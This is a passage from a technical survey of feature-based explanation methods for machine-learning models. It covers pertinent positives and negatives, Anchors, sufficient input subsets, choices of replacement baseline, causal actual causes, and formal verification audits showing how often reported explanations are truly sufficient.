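A pertinent positive only has to preserve the prediction when all other features are at their baseline values, which is a much weaker requirement than sufficiency. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has steady income ($x_1 = 1$) and no unpaid debts ($x_2 = 0$), and the applicant is $(1,0)$. With a baseline of 0, CEM's pertinent positive is $x_1$ alone, because removing the income gives $(0,0)$, which the bank refuses, and $x_2$ is already at its baseline. But if half of the applicants with steady income have unpaid debts, the bank refuses that half, so the rule "steady income" has a precision of 1/2. The pertinent negative is $x_2$, which identifies the missing condition, because adding it gives $(1,1)$, which the bank refuses.

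Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, put Anchors, counterfactuals and Shapley values into one framework that helps to describe what has happened here. Their probability of sufficiency is the chance of the label given the condition, which is the same as precision. Their probability of necessity is the chance of the condition given the label. If both features are coin flips, the example looks like this:

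| Condition | Label with the rest at 0 | Probability of sufficiency | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | approve | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | refuse | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | approve | 1 | 1 |

Each condition alone is fully necessary and half sufficient, so the prediction depends equally on both. The baseline test treats them differently only because the second column records "has debts". If the bank stored "free of debt" instead, the same applicant would be $(1,1)$, the pertinent positive would contain both features, and there would be no pertinent negative.

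The pertinent positive and pertinent negative together aren't always sufficient either. If a third feature, a criminal record, must also be absent for approval, the applicant $(1,0,0)$ has two smallest pertinent negatives, debts and a criminal record, since either is enough for a refusal. CEM returns only one of them. If it returns debts, a reader who combines the two parts gets "steady income and no debts", which again has a precision of 1/2. *Explanations based on the Missing* calls the two parts together "in some sense sufficient", and the qualification is needed because they can omit a feature that must be absent.

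The baseline test is sometimes as good as the full one. In the three-feature loan model of the first section, extra features never hurt an applicant, so a set that is enough for approval when all other features are absent is enough whatever their values. The pertinent positives {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} are therefore true sufficient sets. The test is weakest for refused applicants. Because the bank refuses an applicant who has none of the features, the empty set passes the test for everyone it refuses, and the pertinent positive is empty.

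A set of features can also be sufficient under nearly all ways of filling in the other features, yet fail when those are set to the baseline. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, ran Anchors on MNIST and found that 91.06 percent of the sets remained sufficient when the remaining pixels were given random values, but only 16.06 percent did when those pixels were black. On film reviews, with a placeholder token as the baseline, the figures were 89.1 and 39.6 percent.

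Which test is stricter depends on the data. The same researchers trained networks to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. For MNIST, a network trained with the pixels outside the set replaced by black kept about 24 percent of the image, while one trained with random pixels in their place kept under 1 percent. For film reviews, the sets were larger with random words, at 50 percent of the text, than with the placeholder, at 29 percent. These sizes also depend on how heavily the training penalises large sets. A claim that a set is sufficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the missing features.

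Pertinent negatives also have a counterpart defined over many completions, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan and colleagues) calls a probabilistic contrast set. CEM needs only one change that alters the label, whereas here the label must change with more than a stated probability when the features in the set vary at random and the rest stay fixed.

This difference also explains why *Explanations based on the Missing* describes anchors as global rules that a dataset may not have, whereas pertinent positives and negatives can almost always be found. But Anchors also starts from a single input, and it can return a rule that fixes the whole input if necessary. Pertinent positives are easier to find mainly because they have to meet a weaker requirement.

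### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The CEM team tested the method on three kinds of data in 2018. For MNIST, they ran CEM with and without the autoencoder on a network with an accuracy of 99.4 percent. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to recognise a 2. With it, CEM returned a much thicker tail and more of the curve. The pertinent negatives also became more pronounced, such as the line that turns a 4 into a 9. The team considered the results with the autoencoder easier to interpret. But they report that the pixels CEM selects with the autoencoder include all those it selects without it, and that the classifier is equally confident in both cases. The extra pixels therefore make the explanation more legible but less minimal, because the network doesn't need them.

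The second dataset came from a large corporation whose staff had labelled millions of invoices as low, medium or high risk. A network predicted the label with 91.6 percent accuracy from events such as "the vendor is registered with the company" or "the commodity is on a list of risky ones". One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country and was for a risky commodity. CEM gave the registration and the commodity as the pertinent positive, and the vendor's absence from the government's lists of forbidden parties as the pertinent negative. An expert agreed that the invoice would have been blocked if the vendor had been on such a list.

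Experts judged explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level. They accepted 90.3 percent of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7 percent of its pertinent negatives. For comparison, the team took the positively weighted features from LIME and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a network's output score back through its layers to the input. The experts accepted 86.6 percent of LIME's explanations and 88.2 percent of LRP's. With 45 invoices, CEM's lead over LRP comes to about one invoice and its lead over LIME to fewer than two. The experts were also judging LIME and LRP on a task they weren't designed for, finding features that are enough by themselves. The pertinent negatives, CEM's main novelty, weren't compared with any other method.

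The third experiment used brain scans of 147 people with a diagnosis of autism and 146 without. A single-layer network distinguished the groups with about 61 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for always guessing "autistic". The team examined ten subjects, five from each predicted class. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the brain's visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives lay mostly in the default mode network, a group of regions that is active at rest. LRP identified the visual network in only two of the five. The team noted that the pattern agrees with earlier research on autism and concluded that CEM was superior to LRP here, but a difference of two subjects is weak evidence for that conclusion. The classifier is also wrong about nearly four people in ten, so a faithful explanation of its output may not reveal anything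 true about autism.

The only quantitative check across all three datasets was whether pertinent positives kept the original label and pertinent negatives changed it, and the success rate was 100 percent. CEM returns only perturbations that met this condition during the search, so the result shows that the solver always found one. It is not evidence that the explanations are small, stable or useful.

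The peer reviewers of *Explanations based on the Missing* made several of these points, though their reviews were favourable on the whole. The first reviewer called the idea "very elegant" but found the claims about the MNIST images subjective, doubted that the differences between methods on the invoices were statistically significant, and remarked that "it seems that the experts like everything that the algorithm shows". The same reviewer found pertinent positives much harder to interpret than pertinent negatives, since nothing requires the chosen parts to be meaningful, and asked how to choose $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The second reviewer asked for a principled way to tell when the autoencoder is necessary, asked how CEM chooses among several possible explanations, and noted that the networks were relatively simple and shallow. The experiments are reasonable evidence that CEM can produce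 sensible-looking explanations in different fields, but they don't show that it does so better than other methods.

### Queries in place of gradients

CEM can't explain a decision tree or a model behind a remote service, because neither gives it a gradient. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, removed this restriction with a method called MACEM. Three of them had worked on CEM. MACEM estimates the gradient by nudging the input in $q$ random directions $u_j$ and recording how the output responds:

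$$\widehat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{d}{q\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\mu u_j)-f(x)\big]\,u_j,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\mu$ the size of the nudge. The rest of the solver stays almost the same. MACEM still needs the model's class probabilities, whereas Anchors can work with the label alone. The paper's bound on the estimation error assumes a smooth function, but its experiments use decision trees and random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. A nudge too small to cross one of the tree's thresholds leaves the output unchanged and yields an estimate of zero.

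MACEM also drops the assumption that zero means "absent". Ideally, users supply a baseline value for every feature. Otherwise, MACEM uses the median for numeric features and the most common value for categorical ones. A pertinent positive is then the sparsest input that keeps the original label without moving any feature further from its baseline. A pertinent negative is the input closest to the original that gets a different label without moving any feature nearer to its baseline.

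Categories such as "renter" and "owner" have no natural order, but the solver needs numbers. MACEM's simpler solution orders them by rarity. If a value occurs $c_j$ times and the most common one occurs $c_{\max}$ times, its position is

$$r_j = \frac{c_{\max}-c_j}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

The rarity ordering places three categories that occur 11, 6 and 1 times at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. The solver can move anywhere along this line, but it rounds to the nearest category's position before each query to the model. The alternative method gives each category its own probability and averages the model's output over random draws. This method is better justified theoretically but takes more queries. The experiments use the rarity ordering.

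The definition can rule out useful advice for the loan applicants it is meant to help. Suppose the median income is 40,000 and the bank refuses an applicant who earns 20,000. A pertinent negative may not bring the income nearer to the median, so it can raise it to 60,000 but not to 45,000, even if 45,000 would be enough for approval. Similarly, if most applicants have a job and the rarity ordering puts "unemployed" at the far end, no pertinent negative can change an applicant from unemployed to employed.

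Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on five public datasets, ranging from credit applications to the smell of molecules. Its pertinent positives and negatives had the required label every time, but MACEM, like CEM, searches for inputs with that label. For comparison, the researchers built substitutes from LIME's feature weights. They set all negatively weighted features to the baseline to make a pertinent positive, and all positively weighted features to the baseline to make a pertinent negative. The substitute positives had the required label in 33 to 96 percent of cases, and the substitute negatives in 9 to 49 percent. The substitute negatives also remove evidence, whereas a pertinent negative adds it, so their low scores are a poor measure of LIME.

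The expert ratings are better evidence than the invoice ratings because the experts didn't know which method had produced each explanation, though each field had only one expert. A finance expert judged 50 explanations of a decision tree's predictions and found 41 of MACEM's pertinent positives reasonable, against 34 of LIME's. A neuroscientist who works on smell accepted 43 of MACEM's and 34 of LIME's. The gaps were much larger for pertinent negatives, at 39 against 15 for the finance expert and 40 against 18 for the neuroscientist, but the weak substitute probably accounts for part of that.

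Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared the explanations with the decision trees. For over 80 percent of inputs in two of the datasets, the pertinent positives tended to contain features from near the top of the tree and the pertinent negatives features from lower down. They explain that many inputs of one class can share the same sparsest pertinent positive. An applicant who reads a pertinent positive may therefore learn more about the class than about their own application.

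### Exact answers for simple models

Some models are simple enough not to need a general-purpose solver. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, object that CEM has several parameters to tune, can be very sensitive to them, and offers no theoretical guarantees. They make the required label a hard constraint, which removes the weights $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For a pertinent negative, they minimise $\|\delta\|_1$ subject to a change of label and allow changes in any direction. The pertinent negative is then an ordinary counterfactual explanation, for which efficient methods already exist.

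For a linear classifier the smallest pertinent positive takes only a sort. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let the model be $\text{sign}(w^\top x + b)$, and let the baseline be zero. Feature $i$ then contributes $z_i = y\,w_i x_i$ to the prediction, and a set $A$ passes the baseline test if

$$y\,b + \sum_{i\in A} z_i > 0.$$

Adding features in decreasing order of $z_i$ until the sum is positive gives a set of the smallest possible size. If the contributions are 3, 2, 1 and −1 and $y\,b = -4$, the first feature brings the sum to −1 and the second brings it to 1, so two features are enough. Lopardo and colleagues showed that Anchors follows much the same order for linear text classifiers, but it stops when it reaches a precision threshold.

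Other models take more work. If a pertinent positive may also change the values it keeps, finding one for a linear classifier is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For a general quadratic classifier, the problem isn't convex, and Artelt and Hammer solve it approximately. In both cases they first find a sparse solution and then move the remaining features back towards their original values. If the baseline input already has the right label, the sparse solution is empty. They argue that the user learns little from an empty explanation and suggest showing only the pertinent negative.

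Artelt and Hammer tested the method on four small datasets with between 4 and 30 features. For logistic regression, the pertinent positive always consisted of a single feature, and its average overlap with the pertinent negative was exactly one feature, so that feature always appeared in the pertinent negative as well. For the quadratic classifier, the overlap also equaled the full size of the pertinent positive on all four datasets. Artelt and Hammer describe the overlap as relatively small and consider this a sign that the two halves are informative, but it is small only in absolute numbers.

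With two classes and a linear model, the way to reach either side of the boundary with the smallest L1 penalty is to put the entire change into the feature with the largest coefficient. That feature is the same for every input, so even an exact solution to the optimisation problem carries little information about the individual case.

### What came of it

CEM's line of work has since moved to language models. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, led by Dennis Wei and CEM's co-inventor Ronny Luss. One of its three methods, CELL, edits a prompt until the response changes in a way the user has specified (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024, *CELL your Model*). CELL continues the contrastive half of CEM but is not restricted to additions. The other two methods score parts of the prompt by importance, so the toolkit has no direct successor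 to pertinent positives.

In later work, also at IBM Research, Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output sufficient sets for their own predictions. With black pixels as the baseline, these sets are close to pertinent positives, except that the network learns to produce them during training. The sets passed the baseline test for 96.5 percent of the MNIST test images, and the training lowered the network's accuracy by 1.26 percentage points.

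## What should stand in for the features that are removed?

Whether the remaining features count as sufficient can depend on what replaces the removed ones. In the toy loan model, making savings and guarantors more common raised the precision of steady income from 0.75 to 0.99. If every applicant had exactly one of the two, the precision would be 1, because the bank would approve everyone with steady income.

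Even one dataset can give several answers. Suppose the bank has records of ten past applicants:

| | Savings only | Guarantor only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No steady income | 2 | 1 | 2 |

To test whether steady income is enough, we have to fill in the other two columns somehow:

| Values for savings and guarantor | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Both absent | 0 |
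| Each column sampled separately from the ten records | 0.65 |
| Both columns copied together from any of the ten records | 0.80 |
| Both columns copied together from a record with steady income | 1 |

At the usual threshold of 0.95, steady income passes only with the last method.

### Four kinds of replacement

A fixed baseline, such as a black pixel or a column's average, needs only one query and always gives the same result. Using one assumes that the baseline value carries no information about the label. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for image classifiers in *Back to the Baseline*. An image made up entirely of an uninformative baseline should get about the same score for every class, but for most of the baselines they checked, the network confidently predicted one class.

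The baseline can also determine which explanation method looks best. A common test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how quickly the class score falls. Picard and colleagues ran this test on more than 15 methods with ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even for linear models. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(5, 1)$. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead raises the output by an average of 0.5 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second, which reverses the order.

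Ideally, a baseline would remove information and still leave an image that resembles the training data. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They propose an image optimised to leave the network's penultimate layer inactive, which improves the trade-off but has to be made separately for each network. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the order of the two best methods also depended on the replacement. These studies rank methods that weight features, but a test of sufficiency replaces features in the same way.

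The second option is to take values from other rows of the data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and take the others together from a sampled row. This keeps the sampled features consistent with one another, but not necessarily with the features in the rule. If a rule fixes an applicant's age at 19, the sampled values could include thirty years of work experience. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), such combinations force the model to extrapolate. An average over many rows can also be hard to act on. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), which compares replacement methods for Shapley values on tabular data, argues that imputed values obscure what the input is being compared with.

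Conditional sampling avoids impossible combinations by using only rows that match the features in the rule. But it can give high precision to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the bank's table also has a column for home ownership, which the model doesn't use, and all the homeowners have steady income. In the ten records, everyone with steady income gets approved, so "homeowner" has a conditional precision of 1. If the other columns come from any row, its precision is only 0.5. The conditional figure is useful for predicting the bank's decisions about real applicants, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses. *InstaSHAP* (2025) says that baselines and unconditional sampling have the opposite weakness, because they overemphasise the model's algebra and neglect the statistics of the data. "How do features act in an individual prediction?" concludes that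 the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose.

Conditional sampling also runs out of data quickly. In a table with 10,000 rows, a rule that fixes ten independent, evenly split yes-or-no columns matches only about ten rows. The fourth option is therefore to train a generative model to fill the gaps, such as a language model for missing words or an inpainting model for missing parts of an image. This assumes that the generator has learned which values go together, and any mistakes it makes affect the explanation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that such methods are often complex and can introduce their own artefacts.

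A good generator can also undermine the test by restoring what was removed. If someone removes a dog's ear from a photograph, an inpainting model may paint another ear, and we then learn little about whether an ear is necessary for the prediction. Picard and colleagues found that inpainting didn't resolve the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic.

One can avoid choosing a distribution by requiring the label to stay the same under every possible replacement, but one still has to decide which replacements count as possible. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, for instance, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) allow only values within a fixed distance of the original input.

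### Inputs unlike the training data

The off-distribution problem is that replacement often produces inputs the model will never encounter in use, and its behaviour on them may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. For images, Anchors keeps the superpixels in the rule and pastes another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting distribution "quite unrealistic". A network was more than 90 percent confident that some of these pictures showed a beagle, even when the dog's head was underwater or on a human body. They infer that neither legs nor dry land is essential to the network's prediction of a beagle. They list realistic perturbation distributions as an open problem, and say that their image perturbations can't be used to compare explanations across images.

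A common objection to unnatural inputs is that a fall in the model's confidence could come from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the fall, even if a different model trained on the altered inputs might have behaved differently.

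Their own objection is that an explanation may not reflect what the model has learned from data, though people assume it does. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output comes largely from the model's initial weights and training settings. Explanations could therefore differ between two equally accurate models for reasons unrelated to the data.

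Hase and colleagues measured how five ways of replacing removed words affected the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words from each text. They removed the same words for every method, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement. The two best methods were the mask token and a change to the model's attention that makes it skip the removed words. On film reviews, replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over words proposed by a generative model often gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

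That last result may be unfair to generative replacement, because accuracy can fall when a replacement changes a sentence's meaning, even if the sentence still reads naturally. If the missing word is "terrible", for example, a generator may well propose "wonderful", and a model that then changes its answer is classifying the new sentence correctly.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including incomplete inputs in training. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. This Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

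The training also changed how sufficient the explanations looked. The researchers measured how much confidence a model loses when it is given only the words in an explanation, averaged over several explanation lengths. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the loss for Anchors rose from 11.93 points with the ordinary models to 30.96 with the retrained ones. For the best of many randomly chosen sets of words, it rose from −1.54 (a slight gain in confidence) to 15.38. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. Some of the short explanations for the ordinary models may therefore have looked sufficient only because those models had not been trained on incomplete texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, however, the loss for Anchors fell from 11.98 to 6.07.

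Counterfactual Training can't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a new one. It is also impossible for models available only through a remote service. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not completely remove the influence of random initial weights.

### Five percent of a photograph

The off-distribution problem matters most when a method reports a sufficient set that makes no sense to people. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a method that often finds very small sets, called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). It masks features with their average values and looks for a small set that keeps the model's score for the original class above a threshold:

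1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and permanently remove the one whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until every feature is gone.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they can't reach the threshold by themselves.

Step 1 continues past the first failure because the score can recover after more removals. With $p$ features, it takes $p(p+1)/2$ queries, or 307,720 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. The result is minimal only in the sense that no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient. Because the score can recover, a smaller subset might still be sufficient.

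Since the subsets can't overlap, SIS also misses some explanations. Suppose the loan applicant has steady income, savings and a guarantor, and "absent" is the baseline. If the search removes savings first, it returns income and the guarantor. Only savings remain, and they aren't enough on their own, so the search ends without reporting that income and savings are also sufficient together.

Carter and colleagues chose averages rather than random values from the data because averages take less computation and always give the same result. In their tests, the two affected predictions about equally, whereas zeros changed them more. Some of the subsets that SIS found were clearly meaningful. In 422 networks that each predict whether a particular protein binds to a DNA sequence, the subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the explanations from other methods did.

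Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied SIS to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5 percent of an image's pixels were enough for the networks to reach 99 percent confidence. Four people shown only 5 percent of the pixels classified images correctly 19.2 percent of the time, compared with roughly 94 percent for people shown full images.

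The original search is too slow for ImageNet photographs because they have so many pixels. Batched Gradient SIS is a faster version that uses the gradient to rank pixels and masks many at once. On average, 9.14 percent of an image's pixels were enough for the model to reach 90 percent confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, and for "giant panda" they included bamboo.

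Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that it is a real defect, and that a faithful explanation of such a network ought to look nonsensical. Alternatively, the network may give arbitrary answers to mostly blank images but behave sensibly on normal ones. To test this, they trained new networks on images that kept only the selected 5 percent of pixels, and others on images that kept a random 5 percent. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for three network designs.

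| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. But the search chooses pixels that support the original network's prediction, in the test images too, so the positions of the pixels may reveal that prediction. A new network could then score over 90 percent by learning to decode the positions. The random subsets can't reveal the label in this way, and networks trained on them still did five times better than chance. That is better evidence that a few scattered pixels carry a real signal, though the signal is much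 weaker.

The subsets also transferred poorly between networks that had trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different initial weights reached only 25.8 percent on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that networks can learn many different patterns that all work. The result would also follow from Hase and colleagues' argument, since the initial weights should matter most on unfamiliar inputs.

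Other results suggest the defect affects ordinary use. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them and lower confidence would normally make the subsets larger. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also lowered ResNet20's accuracy on normal test images from 92.5 to 91.0 percent, but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 69.4 to 75.5 percent.

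A sufficient subset is more likely to reflect a real defect if it is also sufficient for networks trained from other initial weights and for networks trained on incomplete images. The most direct test is to give the network ordinary, unmasked photographs of bamboo. If it labels them as pandas, it has a defect that matters in use. Otherwise, the masked image shows only that bamboo is enough when most of the picture is blank.

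### When one feature causes another

Features can also depend on one another causally, in which case changing one should change others. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) represent these dependencies with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and from background factors. They then look for "actual causes" of a prediction, as defined by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An actual cause is a minimal set of features that would change the prediction if their values changed and the effects spread to other features. The definition also allows some of the other features to be held at their actual values. Actual causes are therefore similar to minimal contrast sets.

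Changing a feature in a causal model differs from conditional sampling. Applicants without a negative cashflow may tend to have higher incomes, so conditional sampling would often raise an applicant's income when it removes the negative cashflow. In a causal model where income affects cashflow and not the reverse, removing the negative cashflow leaves income unchanged.

Strobel and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Lower expenses would reduce the score to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing the negative cashflow doesn't change the label by itself because, under the equations, the applicant would then have unsecured exposure. The label does change if the exposure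 is kept absent, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

Their case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. A network flags households for review if it predicts that their benefits may contain an error. It uses 20 yes-or-no features, ten of which follow from the others under federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two other features. A method that treats the features as independent can set that feature to "no" while leaving an elderly member in the household, which is impossible.

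The network flagged 11 distinct household profiles in the test data. Their median number of minimal causes was 23 with the causal model and 50 without it. Only 14.8 percent of the causes found without the causal model exactly matched one found with it. Strobel and colleagues describe another 14.9 percent as spurious, because the prediction no longer changed once they recalculated the dependent features.

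The term "spurious" is questionable, because the same check would reject negative cashflow in the loan example, which changes the label only if exposure stays fixed. The definition of an actual cause permits holding any or all of the other features fixed, and treating the features as independent does exactly this. The 14.9 percent are therefore better understood as changes that wouldn't work by themselves in a real household, which still matters to anyone who wants to act on the explanation.

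In 111 artificial cases, ignoring the dependencies between features produced 59 percent more causes but found only a third of the true minimal ones. About three quarters of the causes found this way did change the prediction but were larger than necessary, because a smaller change would have spread to other features and had the same effect.

The food-assistance network is only slightly more accurate than always predicting the more common answer, at 62.8 percent against 60.3. Strobel and colleagues say this doesn't affect their comparison, because it is about the network's decisions, right or wrong. They add that the 14.9 percent applies only to this network and this causal model. The causal model also leaves out parts of the real rules, such as deductions and state waivers. Most datasets have no regulations that specify how the features depend on one another, so someone has to supply a causal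 model or estimate one from data, and any mistakes in it will change the list of causes.

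## How often are the reported features really enough?

Sampling can show that a set of features usually preserves the prediction, but not that it always does. A thousand completions with the original label don't rule out an exception among the millions that weren't sampled. A verifier can settle the question because it covers all the completions at once. It needs the whole model, written as mathematical constraints, and searches for a completion that keeps the reported features but gets a different label. It returns either such a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

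Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built a verifier for boosted trees, a popular type of model that adds up scores from many small decision trees. Their demonstration model sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, each tree tests one feature, and the class with the highest score wins. These are the scores for a pit viper, along with what each class would get if the feature were different:

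| Class | The pit viper's value | Score | Score if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | has a tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | no feathers | −0.0547 | 0.2853 |
| Bug | not six legs | −0.0552 | 0.1842 |
| Fish | no fins | −0.0549 | 0.1946 |
| Invertebrate | has a backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | gives no milk | −0.0537 | 0.3615 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model correctly predicts "reptile", and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". One call to the verifier refuted this rule, because a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions. The model classifies the toad as an amphibian because it has no tail and no venom. Two of the conditions are also irrelevant, since the model never uses hair or teeth.

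Model counting shows how often a rule fails, which a single counterexample can't, by counting the completions that change the prediction. The rule for the pit viper leaves five of the model's seven features free, which gives 32 combinations, and the model predicts "reptile" for only three of them. If every combination counts equally, the rule's precision is about 0.09. But many of these combinations describe animals that don't exist, such as a feathered creature with six legs, and Anchors draws its completions from a different distribution. Narodytska and colleagues applied model counting to Anchors in 2019 and, according to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023), found a significant likelihood that an input covered by a rule gets the wrong prediction.

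### Removing one feature at a time

A verifier can also build an explanation from scratch. The remove-and-verify loop starts with the whole input, which is always sufficient, and goes through the features one by one:

1. Remove a feature and call the verifier.
2. If the verifier proves that the remaining set is sufficient, leave the feature out for good.
3. If it finds a counterexample, put the feature back.

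A single pass gives a minimal sufficient set. We put a feature back only if the set is insufficient without it. The rest of the pass can only shrink the set, and removing features never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the feature is still needed at the end. An input with $n$ features therefore takes $n$ calls to the verifier, even though it has $2^n$ subsets.

Suppose we test the pit viper's tail first. Without it, the amphibian score can rise to 0.0079, which is still below the reptile score of 0.0290, so we can leave the tail out. Removing any of the next five features would allow another class to score highest, so they all stay. Venom also stays, because the model would classify a viper with neither venom nor a tail as an amphibian. The result is a set of six features.

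If we test venom first, we get a different set. The reptile score can fall to −0.0445, but that is still higher than the other scores, so we can leave venom out. The tail then has to stay. Ignatiev and colleagues report this set. Both sets are minimal, and the order of the tests determines which one we get.

To repair an incorrect explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues run the same loop but test the features outside the explanation first, so the ones inside it are more likely to be kept. Their repair of the pit viper rule keeps "no milk" and "no fins". The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change to the rule, which would be much harder to compute. If an explanation is already sufficient, they start the loop from it to check for unnecessary features.

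### The first audit of Anchors

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked Anchors on five datasets. For each, they trained a boosted-tree model with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, and explained its prediction for every distinct input. An anchor is incorrect if a counterexample exists, redundant if it is sufficient but not minimal, and correct if it is both. The last two columns give the average number of features in the anchors and in the minimal sets that the loop found.

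| Dataset | Features | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct | Size of anchor | Size of proven set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans | 9 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 15 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 11 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

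The number of features needed to guarantee a prediction explains most of the pattern. For the loan model, one or two features are usually enough, and Anchors finds them. For the German credit model, the smallest sufficient sets have 6.3 features on average, so a typical anchor of about two features is too small to be sufficient.

LIME did better than Anchors on four of the five datasets, with 61 to 94 percent of its explanations incorrect. But it had an advantage, because the number of features LIME reports must be set in advance, and the researchers set it to the size of a proven minimal set. Anchors determines the number itself, and it usually stopped adding features sooner.

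Marques-Silva, who took part in the 2019 study, reprints its figures for Anchors rather than conducting a second audit. He draws a stronger conclusion than the study did, that explanations of this kind should not be used where trust matters. He also acknowledges that the audit could be criticized for treating every combination of feature values as possible.

### Counterexamples that couldn't exist

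In the census data, a verifier may refute a rule by pointing to an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the audit with such cases excluded. They looked for rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the status is 'married'". To find them, they ignored the label and treated each feature in turn as the thing to predict. If $\varphi(z)$ means that an input $z$ obeys all these rules, the condition for a sufficient set becomes

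$$f(x_A; z_{\bar{A}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ such that } \varphi(x_A; z_{\bar{A}}).$$

They used 24 public datasets, which became 62 because they divided numeric columns into ranges in several ways. The share of anchors that were sufficient rose sharply for all three types of model:

| Model | All combinations allowed | Impossible ones excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
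| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
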